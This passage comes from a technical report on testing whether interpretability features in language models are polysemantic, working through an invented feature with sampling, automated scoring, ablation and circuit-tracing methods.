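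However, sampling equally from bands of equal width distorts the shares. Twenty-five examples from each band in the table would contain roughly 70 years, 19 symbols and 11 subscripts, because the top two bands supply half of the sample but contain only 30% of the firings. The analyst can correct for this by weighting each band by its number of firings, or avoid it by using quantiles, which put the same number of firings in every band. *DECODE* takes five examples from each of four quantiles. The pipeline in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes five from each quartile and adds up to ten of the strongest. This is sensible for manual work too, as long as the analyst leaves out the extra top examples when estimating shares.

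Deciding how far down the activation range to read is harder. When Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script was barely active, 25% of the tokens were Arabic, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. The weak firings could be a second mode, interference from other features, or a sign that the latent's direction is at a slight angle to the one the model uses. Bricken and colleagues raise this last possibility about weak activations in general. A practical test is to mix examples from the weakest band with tokens on which the feature is silent. If a reader who does not know which are which sees no pattern in either, there is little to gain from reading that band.

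Weak firings may also affect a model's predictions less. Bricken and colleagues argue that larger activations have larger effects, though their argument is strong only for one-layer models. If we assign every firing in the table the midpoint activation of its band, subscripts account for 15% of the firings but only about 6% of the total activation. That would be a good reason to ignore the subscripts in some uses of the feature, but not in a monitor that raises an alarm at any activation above zero.

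### Grouping the examples

Readers should group the examples that activate a feature before describing it. Paulo and colleagues found that a labelling model given only the top examples tends to write a concise description that doesn't fit the rest. When it is given examples from every tenth of the activation range, its description is sometimes too broad to be useful. A person trying to cover years, symbols and subscripts with one phrase would probably also choose something too broad, such as "academic writing".

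Examples are easiest to group by hand when sorted first by the token the latent fires on and then by the text before it. A token histogram automates the first sort by counting how often each token appears in each activation range. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* uses one to examine a latent that fires mainly on apostrophes. Apostrophes dominate its higher activations, and its weaker ones also include similar tokens, such as other punctuation. The latent does not fire on every apostrophe, because separate latents cover words like "I'll" and "don't".

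The same paper plots a histogram for one residual stream dimension that also responds to apostrophes. Apostrophes make up a large fraction of the dimension's strongest activations but very little of the middle and lower ranges. Someone who looked only at top activations could describe both the latent and the dimension as apostrophe detectors, but would be wrong about the dimension.

Histograms work only when a feature fires on a small set of tokens. For the invented feature, every year would have its own bar, so the analyst would need to count classes such as "four digits" instead of exact tokens. Histograms also can't separate modes that share a token, such as the two senses of "bank".

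For larger samples, a program can do the grouping. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations. A separate model converts each excerpt into an embedding, a vector that is similar for texts with similar content. The k-means algorithm then divides the embeddings into five clusters, and a language model labels each cluster using the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which an earlier project had called possibly monosemantic, received labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles before nouns. It isn't clear that this neuron is polysemantic, since numbers and articles both introduce nouns.

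For the invented feature, this method would probably group excerpts by the wrong property. It embeds excerpts of up to 512 tokens, so a citation and a p-value from the same medical paper would look almost identical. It also ranks excerpts by their average activation, so an excerpt with one strong activation among hundreds of inactive tokens would rank near the bottom. Embedding only the few tokens up to and including the firing token would avoid both problems. The number of clusters is also fixed, so k-means will divide even a monosemantic feature into five and may merge a small mode into a large one. PRISM deals with the unnecessary divisions by measuring how similar the five labels are. One of its creators labelled six sets of clusters by hand, and the polysemanticity ratings based on those labels closely matched the automatic ones. This was a small test with a single rater, so an analyst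 should still read several examples from every cluster.

### Testing a mode with small edits

Several hypotheses usually fit the same examples equally well. A feature that seems to respond to citation years might really respond to any year, or to a short token after an opening bracket, the property from the previous section. Small edits to the text can help distinguish between these hypotheses. For example, changing `Smith (2017)` to `in 2017 Smith moved` keeps the name and the year but removes the citation. The table lists what each hypothesis predicts for four pieces of text.

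| Text | Citation year | Any year | Short token after a bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Smith (2017)` | fires | fires | fires |
| `in 2017 Smith moved` | silent | fires | silent |
| `the flood (2017)` | silent | fires | fires |
| `see item (a)` | silent | silent | fires |

One edit is rarely conclusive, because it usually changes several things at once. In the second line, for example, the year has also moved nearer to the start of the text and lost its brackets. It is better to make several versions, place each in a full paragraph and compare the activations with the range in the original sample. Edits can refine a mode the analyst already suspects, but they will not reveal one that is absent from the sample.

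In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) wrote test sentences for latents in Llama 3.1 8B. For a latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", they used four grades of sentence, from one about quantum physics to one about someone sipping a cappuccino. The latent's activation rose with each grade. They adapted the grades from a rubric in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), where randomly chosen latents scored significantly higher for specificity than neurons on an automated version of the rubric.

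Other latents did worse. One labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", because it responded to the token "coff". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired strongly on a photographer's exposure settings. Ronge and colleagues chose these cases by hand, so they do not indicate how common such errors are. Neither latent is clearly polysemantic, since a single description ("the token 'coff'" or "the word 'exposure'") covers all the contexts reported for it. The tests therefore revealed bad labels rather than mixtures.

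### Testing a hypothesis on the whole corpus

Once a hypothesis is precise enough for a program to recognise the context, the analyst no longer has to rely on a sample. Bricken and colleagues tested several latents in this way, using two measures:

- **Specificity:** when the feature fires, how often is the context present? (Statisticians usually call this precision.)
- **Sensitivity:** when the context is present, how often does the feature fire?

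They needed a way to detect each context without using the latent, so they built proxies. A proxy scores a string of text $s$ by

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive when the string is more likely in that context than in the corpus as a whole. For DNA sequences, the proxy assumes random strings of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. It needs at least two tokens, because a single token such as "CAT" also occurs in ordinary text.

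The DNA latent's activations had a correlation of 0.8 with its proxy, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity. The correlation was 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.55 for Hebrew and only 0.38 for base64. A low correlation can result from a flawed proxy. The base64 proxy, for example, also matched hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary had a separate latent. In nearly all the displayed cases where the DNA latent and its proxy disagreed, the proxy had missed a DNA sequence, often because of a space between groups of letters. An analyst therefore has to read the disagreements before attributing a low correlation to the feature.

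Sensitivity can also be low for a harmless reason. The Arabic latent did not fire on the prefix "al-", but another Arabic latent did. Bricken and colleagues consider specificity more important for ruling out polysemanticity. For example, the invented feature could fire on every citation year in the corpus, which would give it perfect sensitivity, and still have a specificity of only 60%.

For this feature, the analyst could use three search patterns as proxies: a year after an author's name, a `p` before a comparison sign, and a character after an underscore in a formula. If these patterns together matched 97% of the firings, the analyst could draw a new sample from the other 3%. A random sample of 100 firings has a 13% chance of missing a mode that accounts for 2% of all firings, but if none of the patterns matched that mode, it would make up two thirds of the new sample.

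This kind of test suits only some features. Bricken and colleagues say they picked contexts that are easy to define, and that most of their features, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no simple proxy.

### The interpretability illusion

A careful reading can still be wrong if all the text comes from one source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues discovered this while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, an early language model that reads a whole sentence at once (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the final vector for a marker at the start of each sentence, which are axes of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons in this report's terms.

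The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels were about people taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each corpus alone suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and novels. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top activations or random sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the corpora, although that figure is approximate because there were so few sets.

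Annotators agreed on a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions, or 82%, compared with 80% for neurons. A random direction is unlikely to have its own function, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is poor evidence that a direction has a function.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. The corpora occupy such different regions of BERT's activation space that a linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

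Neuron 221 could be polysemantic, with one mode in each corpus, or it could have no consistent meaning. A reader cannot tell which from the top sentences. Combining the corpora and reading the overall top ten would not have helped much, because the activation ranges of two corpora's top ten sentences overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, all ten sentences from one corpus produced stronger activations than any from the other, so the combined top ten would have come entirely from one corpus. Sampling sentences from every range of activation strength, separately in each corpus, avoids this problem. Including a few sets of random sentences will show how easily the reader finds patterns that aren't there.

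The study did find some consistent meanings. Within a single corpus, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose in 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs examined. This pattern held for only 1.9% of pairs in all four corpora, but chance alone would produce almost none.

No one appears to have repeated this experiment on a current language model. The closest recent work is *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which studied automatic interpretability scores for latents in Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. The researchers varied the corpus, using general web text, Wikipedia and computer code, and repeated the random draw of examples. For a score that measures how consistently a latent's strong activations fit one concept, the draw alone accounted for 62% to 67% of the variation, so the examples an analyst happens to see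 still matter a great deal. The descriptions of the latents remained similar across conditions by automatic measures of text similarity. This is weak evidence that latents do not change their apparent meaning as drastically as neuron 221 did, because two descriptions can score as similar and still name different contexts.

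## Scoring a description of the feature

An analyst can test a description of a feature by using it to predict where the feature will fire in text that the description's writer did not see. Automated interpretability does this with two language models. An explainer model reads text that activates the feature and writes the description. A judge model reads the description, but not the activations, and predicts how the feature behaves on held-out text. The score measures how well those predictions match the recorded activations.

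The score rates the description, not the feature. A low score can mean that the feature is polysemantic, that the explainer described it badly, or that the judge is weak. A feature with a high score can still be polysemantic.

### What the judge has to predict

The oldest version is simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. As Zhang and Wang describe it, GPT-4 read five of a neuron's top excerpts, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and wrote a description. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token in new excerpts, on the same scale. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher.

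A description's score depends heavily on the text used to test it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* tested each feature on only 640 tokens. Random text of that length would contain no strong activations of most features, so half of the excerpts were top activations, which biases the score towards whatever activates the feature most. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the model predicted activations on the same sequences it had used to write the description, so the test couldn't reveal a mode missing from those sequences.

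Paulo and colleagues replaced the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection scoring, the judge reads a passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing scoring, the judge reads a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. A description that gets the token right but the context wrong, such as "years" for a feature that fires only on citation years, can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. For 100 passages, detection takes about 17,000 input tokens and fuzzing about 20,000, compared with 105,000 for the more efficient form of simulation.

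Detection is now common. SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, uses a version of it with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Van der Ben and colleagues compared simulation, detection and fuzzing with a newer score called purity. For purity, the judge rates how well each passage fits the description, and the score is high if the best-fitting passages also have the highest activations.

They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score when the test is repeated, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. When they drew new examples from the same corpus, no method reached 0.35. Detection, which they judged the most stable overall, scored 0.18 for Pythia-160M and 0.07 for Apertus-8B. When they reworded the descriptions, reliability stayed above 0.8 for detection and simulation but fell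 below 0.3 for fuzzing. Fuzzing's low reliability is hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' finding that it agreed best with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.59 for detection), although the two teams used different SAEs and judges.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw before comparing SAEs. The same precaution makes sense for a single feature: an analyst can score the description on five separate draws and report the range.

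### How a good score hides a mixture

Suppose the explainer labels the invented feature "citation years". Years make up 60% of the feature's firings, so a perfect judge using this label catches 60% of the firings and wrongly accepts no silent passages. Balanced accuracy averages the share of firings the judge catches and the share of silent passages it correctly rejects. Here it is (60% + 100%) / 2 = 80%, although the label misses two of the three modes. A monosemantic feature with a slightly loose label would also score 80% if the judge caught 80% of its firings and wrongly accepted 20% of the silent passages.

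The same label can score from 80% to 100%, depending on which firings the test includes. The table uses the four bands of activation strength from the previous section.

| Firings in the test | Caught by "citation years" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest band only | 100% | 100% |
| Two strongest bands | 87% | 93% |
| Equal numbers from all four bands | 70% | 85% |
| Random sample of all firings | 60% | 80% |

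Paulo and colleagues measured the same effect in real latents. Descriptions written from top activations were better at ruling out passages where the latent didn't fire, but they missed more firings as the activations got weaker.

The simplest remedy is to report the share of firings that the description covers for each mode separately. "Citation years" covers 100% of the firings on years, 0% on symbols and 0% on subscripts, so readers can see that it misses two modes entirely and isn't just slightly loose. This requires grouping the examples by mode first.

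Rare features cause a different problem if the test uses random text. A feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens has a probability of 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 of staying silent throughout a sample of 1,000 random tokens. Any label that leads the judge to predict "silent" every time then gets perfect accuracy, whether it names all the modes, one of them or something irrelevant. Zhang and Wang point out the reverse problem for features that fire on nearly every token, where the sample contains no silent examples to expose false alarms. Paulo and colleagues avoided the first problem by testing each latent on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 silent ones.

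The silent passages, where the feature doesn't fire, also need to be hard enough to rule out labels that are too broad. If 5% of them are academic, a judge given the label "academic writing" accepts every passage where the feature fires and rejects 95% of the silent ones. Its balanced accuracy is 97.5%, far higher than that of the more precise label "citation years". If all the silent passages came from scientific papers, the judge would wrongly accept them all and the score would drop to 50%, the same as guessing. Zhang and Wang recount a similar complaint about simulation scoring from researchers at OpenAI, who found that the description "stop" scored highly for a feature that responded to "don't stop" or "can't stop".

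A perfect score doesn't prove that a feature represents a single concept either. The label "citation years, the p of p-values, and subscripts in formulas" matches every context where the invented feature fires and no others. Zhang and Wang argue that these scores measure whether someone can put a feature's contexts into words, not how many concepts the words cover. To discourage lists, Zhang and Wang ask for descriptions of at most 15 words, but this list has only ten.

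### Ranking activations, and the most dominant latents

Zhang and Wang's own method, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), changes both the judge's task and the choice of latents. An ordinary average over a dictionary counts a latent that hardly matters as much as one that is responsible for a large part of every activation. DAME therefore sorts latents by their mean dominance, which is the average over tokens of

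$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $x$. It then samples 20 latents from each quarter of the ranking. The explainer reads the 20 passages that most strongly activate a latent, without seeing the activation values, and writes one sentence. From the remaining passages, each question presents one with high activation, one with medium and one with low, and the judge has to put them in order using only the description. The score is the share of 20 questions with all three in the right order. Guessing would get about 17%.

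Zhang and Wang applied this to more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 latents. The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8%, and the other three quarters 64.1%. The dominant quarter scored lower than the rest in 65.2% of the SAEs. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸), but it is only 2.3 percentage points, or less than half a question out of 20.

The deficit also varied by SAE design. It was 5.1 points for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of latents active on each token, and 1.1 points for standard SAEs. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant deficit. Zhang and Wang suspect that their versions of these two designs had too many active latents for any of them to be dominant. The median Gated SAE had 1,383 latents active per token, more than the number of dimensions in its input activations. In SAEs trained on artificial data, where they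 controlled sparsity directly, JumpReLU showed the deficit in all 15 cases but Gated in only three, so the explanation fits JumpReLU better.

It is less clear that the deficit reflects polysemanticity. Suppose the description is "citation years" and the three passages contain a year, a p-value and a subscript, in decreasing order of activation. The judge can identify the year as the strongest and has an even chance of ordering the other two correctly. If the latent were monosemantic and all three passages contained citation years, the description would not help the judge rank them, and the judge would be right one time in six. A monosemantic latent can therefore score lower than a polysemantic one, because the task also tests whether the description explains how strongly the latent fires. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that such a score shows neither how many concepts a latent has nor that it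 has only one.

On two SAEs with large deficits of 11.8 and 9.5 points, they also asked the judge yes-or-no questions about marked tokens, and the deficits disappeared. They take this to mean that ordinary scoring doesn't detect the problem. It could also mean that descriptions of dominant latents predict where those latents fire as well as other descriptions do, and fail only at predicting how strongly.

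Several other checks support the result, at least in direction:

- Allowing descriptions of 30 or 60 words on a set of 28 SAEs left the deficit between 4 and 5 points, so dominant latents don't score lower merely because their descriptions are too short.
- Comparing dominant latents with others that fire about equally often left a deficit of about 2 points. The comparison did not match the type of content, and dominant latents may more often respond to grammar or position.
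- The original explainer and judge were both Mistral-7B, a small model. Substituting GPT-5.6 Sol for either or both preserved the average deficit on six SAEs, but its size ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points.
- In 105 SAEs trained on artificial activations built from 128 known concepts, no judge was necessary. The dominant latents were significantly less tied to a single concept in 71 of them.

The artificial data provide the best evidence that the judge did not create the effect, but they are not language. The results for larger language models are mixed. Three-quarters of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B showed a deficit, but only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is no more than chance would produce. (Zhang and Wang also found more near-duplicate directions among dominant latents, including a pattern they call feature sharding.)

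The study gives a good reason to score dominant latents separately when evaluating a dictionary, since a mistake about one of them affects the interpretation of many tokens. But the gap is too small and variable to be strong evidence about an individual latent. Finding that the invented feature is highly dominant would show how much a wrong label would matter, but almost nothing about whether the feature is mixed.

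### Scores that need no description

If the text already has category labels, an analyst can skip the description and compare a feature's activations across categories. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, did this with five datasets, including news articles sorted by subject and words sorted by part of speech. For $k$ categories, let $f_i$ be the distribution of the feature's activations in category $i$, and let $M$ be the average of these distributions. Their concept separability score is

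$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The numerator is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the feature behaves identically in every category, averaging the distributions changes nothing and $D$ is 0. If the distributions don't overlap at all, $D$ is 1, and an activation is enough to identify the category.

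For Gemma-2-2B, Fereidouni and colleagues averaged the score over all the units in a layer. The two SAEs have about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

| Dataset | Model | Smaller SAE | Larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News subjects | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

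The SAEs score higher on every dataset, and the larger SAE always scores higher than the smaller. The smaller SAE also does better than the model on a simpler measure. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech and counted how many were on all four lists. The overlap was about 38% for the model and 18% for the smaller SAE. In both comparisons, the model's units are coordinates of a layer's output vector, not MLP neurons, so the results provide little evidence about how mixed MLP neurons are.

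A unit can also be separable without being monosemantic. A neuron with activations near 2 on sports, 4 on business and 6 on science would score almost 1, even though it responds to all three. The invented feature, which is mixed by construction, scores about 0.46 when its three modes are treated as categories and the four activation bands are used. That is higher than the model's average on any of the five datasets. Any unit that is active in only one category gets the maximum score, which could favour latents that rarely fire.

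A bigger limitation is that the score can only detect mixtures that span more than one category. The news dataset has four categories: world, sports, business and science. Citation years, p-values and subscripts would nearly all appear under science, so the invented feature could look almost perfectly clean.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used words with several meanings instead. Their test has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, such as "space" meaning a physical gap. In the other half, the meaning differs, such as "space" meaning a gap in one sentence and the place astronauts go in the other. A dictionary passes if the most active latent on the word is the same when the meanings match and different when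 they don't. Both halves are necessary because if a dictionary activated latents at random, the most active one would nearly always differ between the two sentences, and the dictionary would score almost perfectly on the second half.

In GPT-2 small, standard SAEs did best, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although the newer designs are meant to rebuild activations more accurately for the same number of active latents. In Zhang and Wang's results, TopK SAEs scored slightly higher on average than standard ones. The models and training settings differed, so neither ranking reliably shows which SAE to use.

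The word test evaluates a dictionary and can't diagnose a particular feature. It checks whether one word activates different latents, but an analyst with a mixed feature wants to know why different words activate the same latent. The invented feature's modes share no words, so the test would miss the mixture. It would also penalise a latent that detects the word "space", even though that latent is monosemantic if the concept is the word itself. Because the test considers only the most active latent, it can miss a difference in meaning that weaker latents represent, or pick a latent unrelated to meaning. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this last problem.

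### How broad one concept may be

All these scores depend on a decision about what counts as one concept. For written descriptions, that decision sets how general a phrase the explainer may use. In labelled data, whoever chose the categories has already made it. Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity only relative to a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. "Pronouns" is one concept at a coarse level and several at a finer one, and held-out text can't determine which level is right.

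A test can determine whether a broad concept predicts the activations as well as a list of narrower ones. For the invented feature, the analyst could score "a short token after an opening bracket or underscore" against the list of three modes, as long as the test text includes cases where the two descriptions predict different activations, such as `user_id`. Even if the list predicts better, someone could still regard the three modes as parts of a single concept, "notation in scientific papers", that the feature covers incompletely. The choice between these interpretations then depends on the feature's effects on the model's output.

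## Testing whether the contexts share one function

Understanding what a feature does requires looking at its effect on the model as well as the text that activates it. A neuron affects the rest of the model through the vector it adds to the residual stream, so two contexts that look unrelated to a reader may activate the same neuron because the same output is useful in both.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28, that contributes to the answer in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, the Gospel's author is John, and the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. It is hard to name a concept that covers both topics and little else, and "John" doesn't appear in an automated description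 of when the neuron activates.

An analyst can look for a shared output like this by reading the tokens the feature promotes, switching the feature off in each mode and comparing how much the model's performance drops, and then tracing which other parts of the model are involved.

### One neuron, one output vector

Neurons in Llama, Qwen and many other recent models multiply two weighted sums of the residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$:

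$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, and $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are learned weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative numbers to almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as the second factor.

The neuron then adds $a\,\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream. The context determines the size and sign of $a$, but the vector $\mathbf{w}$ is fixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

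The positive and negative sides of a neuron are its poles, and an analyst should test them separately. The "John" neuron has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding $-\mathbf{w}$. Someone who looked up the tokens that $+\mathbf{w}$ promotes would get the wrong list.

The invented neuron fires positively in all three of its modes, so it adds the same vector each time, scaled by different amounts. If its function differs between modes, the difference must come from how the rest of the model responds to that vector.

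### Reading the promoted tokens

The quickest test is the direct logit effect, which is the change in each token's logit if no later layer reacts to the neuron's output. Ignoring a rescaling step at the end of the model, the change for token $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = a\,(\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{w})$$

where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the vector the model uses to score that token. If the activation is 4 and the dot product is 0.3, the logit rises by 1.2. That multiplies the token's odds against any unaffected token by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3.

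Suppose the invented neuron does this for `)`, `<` and `}`, the tokens that often follow its three modes. After a citation year, the rest of the model might give `)` a probability of 50% and the other two 0.1% each. With the neuron, `)` rises to 77% and `<` only to about 0.15%. One vector can therefore serve three purposes while barely raising the probability of the wrong tokens, as long as the context has already made them unlikely. The list of promoted tokens would reveal the mixture, because brackets and comparison signs have little in common. A list such as "study", "journal" and "hypothesis" would instead suggest that the neuron has the single function of marking text as scholarly.

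Even a random vector has ten most promoted tokens, and people are good at finding themes in short lists. It helps to mix the neuron's list with a few from random vectors and check that a reader can tell which one is the neuron's.

The direct effect is a reasonable guide for the "John" neuron, because few layers come after it. For a neuron near the start of the model, later layers may transform the output beyond recognition. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, takes those layers into account. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives: here, it gives the change in each coordinate of the model's final vector for a small change in each coordinate at an earlier layer. Averaging the Jacobians over a large number of token positions produces one matrix $\bar{J}$ per layer, and the estimated effect becomes roughly

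$$\Delta_t \approx a\,\big(\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\bar{J}\,\mathbf{w}\big)$$

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that this average gives every position equal weight, even though some positions have gradients noisy enough to corrupt the result. Their J++ lens groups similar activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. In their evaluations, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate concepts that a model used in its reasoning.

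Both lenses still apply a single matrix to the whole layer. If later layers use the invented neuron's output to predict `)` after a year and `<` after a `p`, each lens gives the same blend of the two effects for both modes. An analyst could instead average the Jacobians separately over the examples from each mode and compare the resulting lists.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that each kept roughly the same meaning across most of them, which is some evidence that an output's meaning doesn't change so easily. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the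 result doesn't show how often a model's own neurons behave this way. Still, when a feature's modes differ in strength, as the invented feature's do, a coherent list of promoted tokens cannot rule out that the same vector does one thing at high activation and another at low activation.

### Switching the feature off

The analyst can see what the feature does at its natural strength by running the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the feature's activation set to zero. For a dictionary latent, this means subtracting its contribution from the model's activations. The comparison should use many examples from each mode and record the rise in loss and the tokens that lose probability.

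The table shows a possible result for the invented neuron if its activations are 4 for years, 2 for symbols and 1 for subscripts, and its output vector is unchanged.

| Mode | Next token | Probability with the neuron | Probability without it | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | `)` | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Symbols | `<` | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Subscripts | `}` | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

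Here the neuron helps predict a different token in each mode, which suggests three functions. The rise in loss alone would not have shown this, because a neuron that marks text as scholarly could cause the same rise in all three modes. With such a neuron, however, the same kind of word would lose probability in each mode. Its effect might also appear several words later, because attention can carry the neuron's output to later tokens, so the analyst should measure the rise in loss over the following sentence as well as on the next token.

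A third possibility is that switching the neuron off hurts predictions after years but makes no difference after symbols or subscripts. The neuron would then have one function, and "citation years" would be a fair description of it. The label would still be a bad basis for a monitor, because the neuron also fires on symbols and subscripts.

If removing a neuron causes no visible damage, that is weak evidence that it has no function, because other neurons may serve the same function. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the knowledge was spread out but still interpretable. When removing one neuron has no visible effect, the analyst can look for a small change in the logits or switch off several neurons with similar outputs together.

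### Tracing what drives the feature and what uses it

The last test examines the feature's connections in each mode. Which earlier neurons made it fire, and which later ones responded to its output?

Switching off every neuron in turn would be slow, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate of a neuron's contribution to a logit is its activation multiplied by the derivative of the logit with respect to that activation. For the invented neuron on a citation year, that is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. One backward pass gives this estimate for every neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a complete circuit-tracing method on gradient-based attribution. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuit tracing as SAE latents, which weakens one reason for training a dictionary first.

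Tigges and colleagues use tracing to count a neuron's functions. For different contexts in which the neuron fires, they trace the upstream neurons that drive its activation and the downstream neurons that use its output. These make up the neuron's subcircuit in each context. The researchers cluster the subcircuits and call each cluster a mode. Two firings belong to the same mode if they involve similar parts of the model, even when the texts look different. (Elsewhere in this report, "mode" means a group of similar contexts.) In one example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

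For the invented neuron, the method would list how much other neurons contributed to each firing. A citation year might get 60% of its input from neurons that detect author names and 40% from neurons that detect opening brackets. The `p` of a p-value might get half from the bracket neurons and half from neurons that detect statistical language. Both lists include the bracket neurons, so whether the two firings fall into one cluster depends on the similarity threshold. Someone still has to choose that threshold, even though comparing subcircuits replaces a judgement about the meaning of text with a measurement.

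Tracing real examples is important because the weights alone can suggest a function that the model never uses. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that a large weight can connect two components that are never active together in real text. Anthropic researchers had already seen many connections in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that went unused across millions of tokens.

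Upstream and downstream evidence can also conflict. The "John" neuron presumably gets its input from different sources in text about passwords and in text about the Bible, but it promotes the same token in both. Someone studying what the neuron contributes would call that one function, though predicting when it fires requires knowing about both sources.

The table sets out which results would show one function for the invented neuron and which would show three.

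| Test | One function | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted tokens | One related group, such as "study" and "journal" | Unrelated groups, such as `)`, `<` and `}` |
| Switching off | Similar words lose probability in every mode | A different token loses probability in each mode |
| Tracing | The same later neurons use the output in every mode | Different later neurons use it in each mode |

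If the tests conflict, the second and third deserve more weight than the first, because they show what happened in particular contexts. If the contexts turn out to share one function, the neuron needs a better label, based on the output, rather than splitting. Splitting makes sense if there are three functions.

### The case for returning to neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons would pass tests like these. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for polysemanticity and now thinks the field misread it. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis.

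A neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars was the standard example of a mixture. Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another famous example, from 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They took this for superposition and thought later neurons recovered the car from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit that shows such a recovery.

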